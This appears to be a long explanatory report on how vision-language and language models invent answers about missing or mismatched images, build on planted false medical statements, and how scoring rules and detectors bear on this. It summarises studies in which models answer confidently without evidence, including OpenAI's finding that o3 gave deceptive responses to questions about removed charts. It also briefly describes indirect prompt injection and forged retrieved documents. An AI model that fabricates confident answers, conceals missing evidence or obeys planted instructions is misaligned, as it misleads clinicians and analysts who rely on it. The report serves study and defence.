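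Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy that images provided. Their results for Gemini 3 Pro on this medical test are a slight exception. The model scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, so images added 39.9 percentage points.

The multiple-choice prompts also told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them no option to decline. These scores therefore show how much the text reveals about the answers. The 200 open questions are better evidence that models fail to react to a missing image.

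A model can score well on a medical imaging test without seeing any images. Asadi and colleagues trained the "super-guesser", a small language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions it beat every leading vision-language model they compared, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones. Because its training questions came from the same source as the held-out ones, it could learn which options that source tends to make correct. A high score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays.

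GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three tests where Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. In the test that covers 30 academic subjects, it scored lower with this prompt in 23 subjects and higher in five. The researchers suspect that when a prompt implies that an image is there, the model picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and the added text also asked for written reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, a tester who asks a model to guess may underestimate how well it can answer without the image.

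To repair the tests, the team proposed removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from three tests. Lucky guesses could explain some of these removals, since three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49%. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to ten kinds of question with five models. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% they would expect from random guessing. It flagged 17.5% of the open questions, which have no options to guess from and need more than a yes or no.

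### Results for other models

Before the Stanford study, OpenAI ran a similar test, asking its models questions about scientific charts with every chart removed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classed 87% of responses from the older model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks, including requests with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

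Asadi and colleagues at Stanford still found high mirage rates in a group of models that included GPT-5. Their test and OpenAI's used different questions and scoring methods, and the Stanford team also tested versions with little or no reasoning. OpenAI's test also closely resembled its training exercises, so the low rate it found for missing charts may not carry over to missing X-rays or licence plates.

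The improvement wasn't stable either. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking at first seemed more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of declining to answer. Many decision aids need strict formats because another program reads their output. If a form has a required field for the number of launchers, the model can't report that the evidence is missing without breaking the format.

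Ahmed and colleagues gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 4,751 questions with the images removed. On average, the models answered without mentioning the missing image for 86% of microscopy questions, 80% of expert medical questions and 33% of questions about writing in photographs. They declined most often when the answer could hardly come from anywhere but the image. GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 79% of cases, so the test provides little information about that model. Ahmed and colleagues call the whole test exploratory. None of these tests covers the flagship models released since the summer of 2026.

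### What training loses when a model ignores the image

Ahmed and colleagues explain mirages through the training loss. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the correct answer. The best possible model that uses both question and image has an average cross-entropy loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, which is the uncertainty that remains about the answer when both are known. The best model that ignores the image has an average loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

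$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this amount is small, and a model that ignores the image can get almost the lowest possible loss.

Suppose an aid has to answer "Is there a launcher in this yard?", and the picture always settles the matter. A model that reads every picture perfectly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores the pictures can do no better than the best constant guess. If 95% of the training answers are "no", that guess gives "no" a probability of 0.95, and its average loss is

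$$0.95 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.20.$$

| Share of "no" in the training answers | Accuracy without looking | Loss without looking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

A model that starts out giving "yes" and "no" equal probability has a loss of 0.69. If 95% of the correct answers are "no", it can reduce the loss to 0.20 by learning that base rate, and it needs the image only to reduce the remaining 0.20. Vision-language models usually build on language models that have already learned much about which answers go with which questions, so Ahmed and colleagues expect the text to dominate early in training.

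But 0.20 is still more than zero, so training continues to favour a model that uses the image. Real models do use images. In the test with five models, average accuracy on questions about scanned documents was 12% without the image and 89% with it. A model can read pictures well and still produce mirages when they are missing. The small loss explains why a model may rely on the question, but not why it fails to mention that the picture is missing.

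### Filling in the likeliest image

In ordinary training data every question comes with its own image. Training never checks what the model does with a blank image or the wrong one, just as it never checked the classifier's score for thick cloud in the earlier example. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \sum_{v} p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q).$$

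Here $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability of image $v$ given question $q$, estimated from the training data. If one kind of image is much more likely than the rest, the result is close to the answer for that kind of image.

Suppose the question "How many launchers are in this picture?" appeared in training only with pictures that showed one launcher 60% of the time, two 30% of the time and three 10% of the time. Without a picture, the model would give those answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. It would give "none" a probability of zero even if most yards are empty, because nobody asked that question about an empty yard. Ahmed and colleagues explain the invented diseases in the same way, saying that images enter the training data because they show something noteworthy.

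The example also suggests why a mirage sounds so certain when the model's best guess has a probability of only 0.60. Once a language model has written "one launcher", everything that follows has to fit one launcher, so the paragraph doesn't show the 40% probability the model gave to other answers. That doubt would show only if someone asked the same question many times. Consistent with this explanation, Gemini 3 Pro gave a range of diagnoses over its 200 runs.

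Ahmed and colleagues assume the averaging but do not prove it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) detected signs of mirages in models' internal activations. They suspect that some mirages involve a false internal image and others involve only habits learned from text.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train the part of the model that passes image features to its language component, so that each question matches its own image better than four others. They then show the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. This second stage trains the model to answer correctly when it has the right image and to refuse in the other three cases.

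They applied this to ten open models, some of them several times with different random seeds, which made 15 training runs. On 1,000 new questions, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage had been between 0.450 and 0.882. After training it was between 0.029 and 0.181. The averages over four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show which cases improved:

| What the model received | Error | Rate before | Rate after |
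|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirage | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 0.375 | 0.244 |
| Right image | Refusal | 0.026 | 0.148 |

The last row of the table shows how often the model wrongly declined valid images. The rate ranged from 0.035 to 0.250 across the four runs and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. One run of a different model, InternVL3-8B, reduced the mirage rate to 0.029, the lowest of all, but declined 0.443 of the valid images, and its accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.359.

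How much the extra refusals matter depends on how often images go missing. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 requests and the image is blank in 100 of them. At the average rates in the table, the training would prevent about 74 mirages and add about 1,200 refusals on good images. If the 100 faulty requests contained another patient's scan instead, the training would prevent about 13 mirages, with the same number of extra refusals. A few lines of ordinary software can check whether an image arrived, without refusing any good ones.

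Many of the extra refusals must have replaced wrong answers, because Qwen's accuracy on valid images averaged 0.491 after training, compared with 0.470 before. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained on the same questions without any refusals. In a smaller test, that version reached an accuracy of 0.562, against 0.518 for the version trained on all four cases.

The version trained only on valid images also produced mirages on 96% of the blank and wrong images, up from 45% before any extra training. It had become better at answering questions about real images but much worse at detecting when the right image was missing. This fits the idea that mirages come from cases that training leaves out. On its own, the first stage, which strengthens the link between question and image, raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. Ahmed and colleagues had predicted that this stage would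 not be enough, since it doesn't teach the model what to do without valid evidence.

The training protects mainly against the kinds of input its examples cover. A version trained on valid and black images stopped producing mirages on black images, but still produced them on 92% of wrong images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall mirage rate at 0.773. However, when the researchers blurred valid images, the fully trained model's refusal rate rose from 0.292 to 0.630, although its training had not included blurred images. A model that has learned to decline when it can't find what the question asks about may therefore also become more careful with damaged images.

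The misrouted scan remains the hardest case. The highest remaining mirage rates were on chest X-rays, where a wrong image looks most like the right one. Some of these errors may be impossible to fix through training. If a doctor asks whether there is fluid in the lungs and the system attaches another patient's X-ray, even a perfect reader would be fooled, unless the image carried a name or contradicted something in the question. Comparing patient numbers would help more than improving the model.

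Instructions worked less well than training. When Ahmed and colleagues told the unmodified Qwen model to abstain if the image didn't support an answer, its mirage rate fell to 0.070, but its refusal rate on valid images was 0.380. Telling it to answer directly doubled its mirage rate from 0.447 to 0.899. The same instruction raised the trained model's rate only from 0.139 to 0.156, so training may also help with the strict formats that GPT-5.2 had trouble with.

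All these rates are probably somewhat too high, because another AI model judged the responses and counted more mirages than people did when they checked a sample of 420. Asadi and colleagues' judging method overcounted even more on wrong images, but it agreed well with people on blank images, which are closest to the missing images in the Stanford study.

### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues describe another incentive in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most of the well-known benchmarks they reviewed give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while declining earns none. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

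Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is more than zero only when $p > c/(1+c)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. How high the threshold should be depends on how harmful errors and refusals are. Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it.

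OpenAI's figures for two small models show how much the scoring rule matters. The models were tested on short factual questions without web access.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any threshold above about 4% reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. More recent models also show that greater accuracy doesn't always come with greater honesty about doubt. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model is more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but invents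 factual claims slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently while it was unsure.

One reply to Kalai and colleagues is that companies don't have to train their models to suit public tests. OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't do a task, without waiting for the benchmarks to change. In the table, the model that declined half the questions scored only two points lower in accuracy. This suggests that such training need not reduce accuracy much, though two points may still matter to a company competing for first place.

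The scoring rule also can't be the source of every mirage. The cross-entropy loss that Ahmed and colleagues used already penalizes confident errors heavily, yet training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate to 96%. Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to the statistics of the first stage of training, and argue that they survive later stages because of how tests are scored.

A penalty works only if the model's confidence falls when the evidence is missing. If a model is 95% confident in an invented diagnosis, it will give that diagnosis under any threshold below 95%.

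Even perfect calibration would not stop some mirages. In the earlier example, an aid answers "empty yard" with 95% confidence for a black frame. If 95% of yards in the region are empty, that confidence is exactly right. Under a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so answering earns $0.95 - 9 \times 0.05 = 0.50$ points on average, while declining earns 0. The scoring rule therefore rewards answering, even though the frame shows nothing of the yard. An analyst who knows the base rate learns nothing from the answer, and one who assumes it is based on a view of the yard will cross the yard off the list. To discourage such answers, a test has to include black and mismatched images and count every answer about the missing scene as wrong, even if it happens to be true.

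## Answers built on false or contradictory material

Software can't check whether a sentence is true as easily as it can check whether a picture arrived. Suppose an analyst gives the aid a clear picture of an empty yard and an invented report that two launchers arrived there on Tuesday. If she asks where the launchers probably came from, the aid may compare bases and routes in detail without mentioning that the yard is empty.

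In many of the experiments below, the model answered correctly when the false statement was absent. It had the information it needed to reject the statement, but still based its answer on it when the statement was present.

### Why a model builds on a false statement

A language model writes a reply $y$ to an input $x$ one token at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

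The false report is part of $x$, so it can affect every factor. In most of the documents a model learns from, later passages agree with earlier ones. A clinician who mentions diabetes in a hospital note goes on to discuss blood sugar and rarely questions the diagnosis. A model that predicts such text well has learned to continue from whatever the document has already stated. Once the model has written a first sentence that assumes the two launchers are real, the rest of its reply has to fit that sentence, as happens in mirages.

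Training for helpfulness also encourages models to accept the user's framing, because an answer within it usually seems more helpful than an objection. *When helpfulness backfires* examines how this can lead models to go along with false medical requests. According to Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, the models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical queries even though they had the information to do so. Targeted training reduced this failure.

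The model also has no separate channel that marks a source as trusted. The question, the report and the developer's instructions all enter as one sequence of tokens. Chat formats label who supplied each passage, but the labels are tokens too, and they show only how a text arrived, so a genuine report and an invented one would both be labelled as documents.

Going along with a statement isn't always a mistake. Medical guidelines change after a model's training ends, and a good aid should follow the new one. Suppose an aid gives treatment B a 10% chance of being right, and a note then recommends B. By Bayes' rule,

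$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{note})}{P(\text{not } B \mid \text{note})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{P(\text{note} \mid B)}{P(\text{note} \mid \text{not } B)}.$$

If such notes are 30 times as likely when B is right as when it is wrong, the chance that B is right rises to 77%. If the note is a patient's hunch and the ratio is only 2, the chance rises to 18%. A ratio of 30 might be reasonable for ordinary hospital notes but dangerously high for planted ones, which can recommend B whether or not it is right, just as an inflatable decoy can suggest a launcher where there is none.

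### Planted errors in clinical questions

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the best-known experiment in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one fabricated term, such as a made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to several models, first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that some of the information might be inaccurate. The models often confidently explained the non-existent condition.

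eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* reports that the team tested six models on 300 cases, and that the models went wrong between 50% and 82% of the time. Medical Economics (2025) gives the top rate as 83%. The warning reduced the average from 66% to 44%. One of the study's leaders described this as cutting the errors nearly in half, but on those averages it is a reduction of one third.

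Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, inserted one fabricated detail into otherwise standard cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a prompt designed to prevent this reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

Repeating an invented term may do little harm if the recommendation is still right. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether false statements change the answer itself. They gave models 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, then repeated each question with one added sentence that falsely supported one wrong option. They tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings.

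Adding the false sentence cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models then missed 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Random variation between runs explains little of this, because in 45.4% of cases the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting, answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly but then missed 65.0% of those. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning answered 81.3% correctly and then missed 36.1% of those.

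Models lost 18.5% of their right answers when the false sentence appeared to come from a patient, and 69.5% when it appeared to come from an official source, such as a guideline or a discharge note. A careful reader might also trust official sources more, but the models still lost 65.2% when the false sentence had no source at all. Invented exceptions to a rule and invented thresholds did more damage than irrelevant but eye-catching details.

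A false sentence can mislead a model without containing a medical argument. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 *MedMisBench* questions to compare the benchmark's fabricated evidence with a bare assertion that the same wrong option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, the small R1-14B and the large OSS-120B. They also used another model to judge whether each response mentioned the added sentence.

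| Model | Gave the planted answer: fabricated evidence | Gave the planted answer: bare assertion | Response never mentions the evidence | Response never mentions the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The right half of the table comes from a subset of 1,153 questions in which the added sentence named no source. This bare assertion changed more answers than the fabricated evidence did, and the text that a doctor would read mentioned it less often. GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention the fabricated evidence.

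A bare assertion misleads the models more effectively than invented evidence, perhaps because they can compare the evidence with what they have learned about medicine but have nothing to compare the assertion with. The exam format may also contribute, since a sentence printed after the options looks like a hint from whoever set the question, and such hints are usually true. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that their added sentences are cleaner than the errors in real patient records, so the percentages probably don't apply to hospitals, though the models' tendency to accept false statements might.

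*MedMisBench* also has some noise in its answer key. Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers to review a sample of the items. For 84.3% of them, the reviewers judged that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added. For some of the others, a model may have had good reason to change its answer.

The panel separately reviewed 89 responses and judged that 34 were wrong, had built on the false sentence and could cause serious harm. At least 75 of the 89 were wrong, a higher share than in the benchmark as a whole, so 34 in 89 is not the rate of serious harm to expect in everyday use.

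Warnings helped less here than with invented diseases. When Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added context might be false, outdated or misleading, the share of lost answers fell by only 10 to 14 percentage points. A false rule about a real drug is harder to detect because it looks like hundreds of true ones, while an invented disease has a name that appears nowhere in the medical literature.

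Warnings can also make a model doubt things that are true. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking the assumptions behind questions poorly makes general question answering worse. A hospital testing a warning therefore needs to count the true details the model rejects as well as the false ones it accepts.

### How one false document can decide an answer

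Many aids use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for the few passages most similar to the user's question and adds them to the question before the model sees it. The model writes its answer from those passages, so the aid can use reports newer than its training data.

The search step ranks passages by how well they match the question, and a false passage can match perfectly. Suppose a collection holds a million reports and only one of them, a forgery, mentions the yard the analyst asks about. The collection is 99.9999% genuine, but everything the model receives about that yard is false. The risk therefore depends much more on the share of false passages among the few retrieved for a given question than on their share of the whole collection. An attacker can raise the share retrieved by writing a page to match the question.

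In *MedMisBench*, false statements did much less damage when models also received contrary evidence. Models given a single false statement lost 51.5% of their right answers. Zhou and colleagues also gave models a full set of statements for each question, with a true one for the right option and a false one for every wrong option. Models then lost 18.7% of their right answers, and average accuracy was 70.5%, nearly the same as with no statements, even though the false statements outnumbered the true one on questions with more than two options. The main experiment didn't test a search system.

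However, the false statements in that test contradicted each other, since each supported a different option. An attacker who planted five pages would make them all support the same answer. A single mistake can also spread without an attacker. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that doctors copy old notes forward until a wrong diagnosis reads like confirmed history. If a model has only the text, repeated copies of one error look like separate sources.

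Models also give more weight to documents that look official. Researchers from Mount Sinai and elsewhere tested this with hospital discharge notes and social-media posts that contained medical errors. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), errors in the discharge notes misled the models more often. Reuters and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* both put the number of models at 20, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine leading ones. Trusting a discharge note more than a post is sensible on average, but a forger can exploit that trust by presenting false information as a discharge note.

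False facts are a different problem from hidden instructions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone embeds instructions in a web page, clinical note or other material that the model reads. A hidden instruction might be "report that the yard is empty", while a false fact might be "the yard has been empty since May". Developers can aim for a simple rule that the aid never follows instructions found in a retrieved document. No such rule works against false facts, because the aid retrieves documents in order to use the facts in them.

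How well a model refuses unsafe instructions is weak evidence of how well it detects false details. A Mount Sinai-led team tested 20 open models on clinical cases with openly unsafe instructions and found that short safety reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% (Market Business News, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). The study didn't test whether the models could spot a false detail, so it doesn't show that the same reminders would protect against planted facts.

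### When video, sound and text disagree

A false statement can also contradict other evidence the aid receives at the same time, which should make it easier to catch. Al Nazi and colleagues designed OMD-Bench (March 2026), the mismatched-input test mentioned earlier, to study such conflicts. Its 255 questions cover 27 objects and events, and each requires recognising the thing and knowing a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. Each question has five options, including one to decline.

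The team made eight versions of each of 255 questions by replacing every possible combination of video, sound and text with mismatched material. They did this once with real video and sound and once with AI-generated clips, for a total of 4,080 items. Human annotators decided whether the evidence in each item supported an answer.

Gemini 2.5 had the highest accuracy of the ten models when nothing was replaced. These are its results on the AI-generated clips, without any request to reason step by step:

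| Channels replaced | Right choice | Average confidence | Declined | Annotators declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 99.7% | 1.2% | 0% |
| One | 91.0% | 99.3% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Two | 70.5% | 98.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Three | 60.0% | 96.9% | 59.6% | 97.6% |

With two channels replaced, accuracy fell by 26 points and confidence by 1.2 points. In the bottom row, the right choice is nearly always to decline, and the score measures confidence in whichever option the model picked, including declining. The 96.9% therefore partly reflects correct refusals, where high confidence is appropriate. But the model was right only 60% of the time, so its confidence was about 37 points too high.

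The annotators' standard for the third row is open to question. When, for example, a video showed a guitar, the sound was thunder and the text described a dog, the annotators usually chose an answer because one option had more support than any other. An intelligence analyst whose three sources described three different things might well prefer the aid to decline to answer. Al Nazi and colleagues count those refusals as excessive, so their figures may overstate how much of the caution was unwarranted.

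The models relied heavily on text. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the sound. People could identify the object from any one of the three about 93% to 95% of the time, so the text wasn't simply easier to recognise. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the written descriptions may have contained other useful clues. This reliance on text is worrying in an aid that reads reports alongside pictures, because an outsider can usually forge a paragraph more easily than a satellite feed.

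The answer options also helped the models. Without them, the accuracy of two versions of Qwen's model dropped by 25 points on matching inputs and by more than 60 points when two channels were replaced. An analyst who asks an open question might therefore get worse results than those in the table.

All of these models are now old. The newest Google model tested is Gemini 2.5. Google has since released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may handle conflicting channels better. Its *MedMisBench* results give little reason to assume so, although that test used only text.

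A set of answer options can falsely imply that one of them is right. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models on questions about 1,680 medical images, then replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but eight measures of uncertainty barely changed. The models had been only 34% to 47% accurate on the original questions, and none was a leading model of 2026.

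The uncertainty score did not change in response to the missing option, but a high score on the original question helped predict that a model would change its answer after the replacement.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them detect false statements. *MedMisBench* tested four models at two reasoning settings each.

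| Model | Reasoning setting | Right answers lost to one false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None → medium | 39.6% → 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low → medium | 42.6% → 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low → high | 61.7% → 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal → medium | 37.5% → 54.0% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly and hurt both Gemini models. With more reasoning, Flash-Lite answered 77.6% of the original questions correctly, up from 71.0%. But multiplying the averages shows that it kept its right answer on roughly 36% of all questions, down from 44%, so the result can't be explained only by the extra right answers being the easiest to overturn. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives an increase from 45% to 52%.

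In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or too little information. Training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones.

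Reasoning models may detect that a problem is unsolvable and answer it anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when they answer both. A likely explanation is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues described. If training rewards only right final answers to problems that have one, a model gets no practice at stopping without an answer. OpenAI's results with missing charts fit this, since gpt-5-thinking, which had been trained to admit when it could not solve a task, did far better than o3, another reasoning model.

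In OMD-Bench, asking for step-by-step reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to the annotators in how often they declined to answer. This does not necessarily contradict *AbstentionBench*, because Al Nazi and colleagues averaged the gap between model and annotators over inputs with zero, one, two and three channels replaced. Three of those four cases call for an answer, so a model can improve its average by declining less often in all four.

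On the AI-generated clips, reasoning lowered Gemini 2.0's rate of declining to answer from 44% to 24% when two channels were replaced, bringing it closer to the annotators' 1%. When all three were replaced, the rate fell from 81% to 51%, much further from the annotators' 98%. The model's average gap from the annotators still narrowed slightly, from 21 to 20 points. Across all ten models, the average rate of declining on fully mismatched inputs fell from 52% to 45%. Reasoning mostly helped the models use the evidence that was left, but many also became more willing to answer when there was none.

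Reasoning also raised confidence. For six of the eight models with available scores, confidence was at or near 100% however many channels the researchers had replaced. This is probably partly due to the effect of context on token scores that Kim and Kang measured. After a paragraph in favour of option C, the letter C is almost certain to follow. An aid that displayed this confidence score would show users nearly 100% whether or not the evidence matched.

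Linzmayer and Elhadad studied when a false sentence added to a question begins to affect a model's reasoning. They took 40 reasoning texts in which R1-14B had reached the planted answer without mentioning the false sentence. They cut each text off at various points, attached the beginning to the same question without the false sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. Any preference for the planted answer then had to come from the reasoning already written. The planted answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the reasoning when the false sentence contained fabricated evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

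This suggests that invented evidence shapes the argument early, so every later step builds on it. The late effect of the assertion is harder to interpret, because models may also commit to an answer late in ordinary reasoning, and the experiment did not include undisturbed texts for comparison. It also tested only one small model.

More reasoning about the same input can't add information from outside it. Zhou and colleagues let two Gemini models search the web and check their sources before answering a set of very hard expert questions. Without search, a false sentence made Gemini 3.1 Pro lose 81.5% of its right answers; with search, it lost 16.1%. Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%, so a model also has to be good at weighing what it finds. The questions come from a published test, which might have made helpful pages easier to find than they would be for a new patient or an unknown yard, and nobody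 had planted false pages among the search results.

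## Detecting that an input cannot be trusted

Web search helped the Gemini models because it gave them information from outside the question. Most published methods for detecting bad inputs use only the input and the model's response to it to calculate a suspicion score, and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. This catches some damaged, unfamiliar and attacked inputs, but it can't catch a forgery that looks exactly like a genuine input.

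### Signs that the model is unsure

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the confidence score is low. It needs no extra computation, but it fails whenever the model is confidently wrong. Engineers can instead train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ their average over all $M$ networks. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The disagreement is

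$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

In the first section's example, five networks all gave "launcher" a score of 0.60 for a vehicle under netting. For a vehicle seen from a new angle, they gave scores of 0.98, 0.15, 0.90, 0.07 and 0.90. If we treat everything other than "launcher" as one class, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.67 in both cases. Each network's own entropy for the netted vehicle is also 0.67, so the disagreement is 0. For the new angle, the networks' own entropies average 0.28, so the disagreement is 0.39. An alarm with a disagreement threshold of 0.2 would flag only the vehicle seen from the new angle.

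Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that models in an ensemble disagree less as engineers add more familiar training data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. They trained a final layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. With more training pictures, this uncertainty became less useful for detecting other objects, until it was hardly better than a single model's confidence. But the test varied only the final layer. Whole networks with different starting weights can agree on every training picture and still disagree about unfamiliar ones, so adding data may weaken detection less in real ensembles.

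Engineers can ask a language model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If it answers "one launcher" seven times out of ten, its uncertainty on this measure is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Repeated sampling could expose some made-up answers, since the model may invent something different each time.

In the clinical image test described earlier, Fazla and colleagues compared this kind of sampling, with ten answers per question, to measures that need less computation. The best measure overall was the probability of the token for the chosen option, such as "C". It needs only one run and was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones for 11 of the 12 models. Even so, its highest AUROC was 0.72, for the largest Qwen model, compared with 0.66 for agreement between samples. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the two figures were 0.64 and 0.57.

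The uncertainty measures were often least useful where the model made the most mistakes. The largest Qwen model was right on 69% of questions about MRI scans, where the measures worked best. On tissue slides and endoscopy images, it was right only 32% to 34% of the time, and no measure had an AUROC above about 0.6. For one small model, however, the token measure separated right from wrong answers better on the kinds of image where accuracy was lower.

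Uncertainty was more useful for finding right answers that would change if the question were altered. Fazla and colleagues added a "none of the options is correct" choice to questions that still contained the right answer. The largest Qwen model's uncertainty on the original questions predicted which of its right answers would become wrong, with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC fell to 0.65 when the new choice replaced the right answer. Fazla and colleagues don't consider the signal strong enough to predict individual cases reliably, but a tester could use it to choose answers for closer review.

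### Distance from the training data

Another group of detectors measures how unusual an input looks to the network. To calculate a Mahalanobis score, engineers run the training pictures through the network and record their features just before the final layer. They compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features normally vary. For a new picture with features $e(x)$, the squared distance to the nearest class is

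$$d^2(x) = \min_c\; (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

A large distance raises an alarm. Suppose two independent features of launcher pictures have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture that differs from the launcher average by 2 units on only the first feature has a squared distance of $(2/2)^2 = 1$, which is ordinary. If it differs by 2 units on only the second feature instead, the squared distance is $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$, which is very unusual.

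This works only if the network has learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar object. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The lorry with a drainpipe could pass as a launcher for the same reason.

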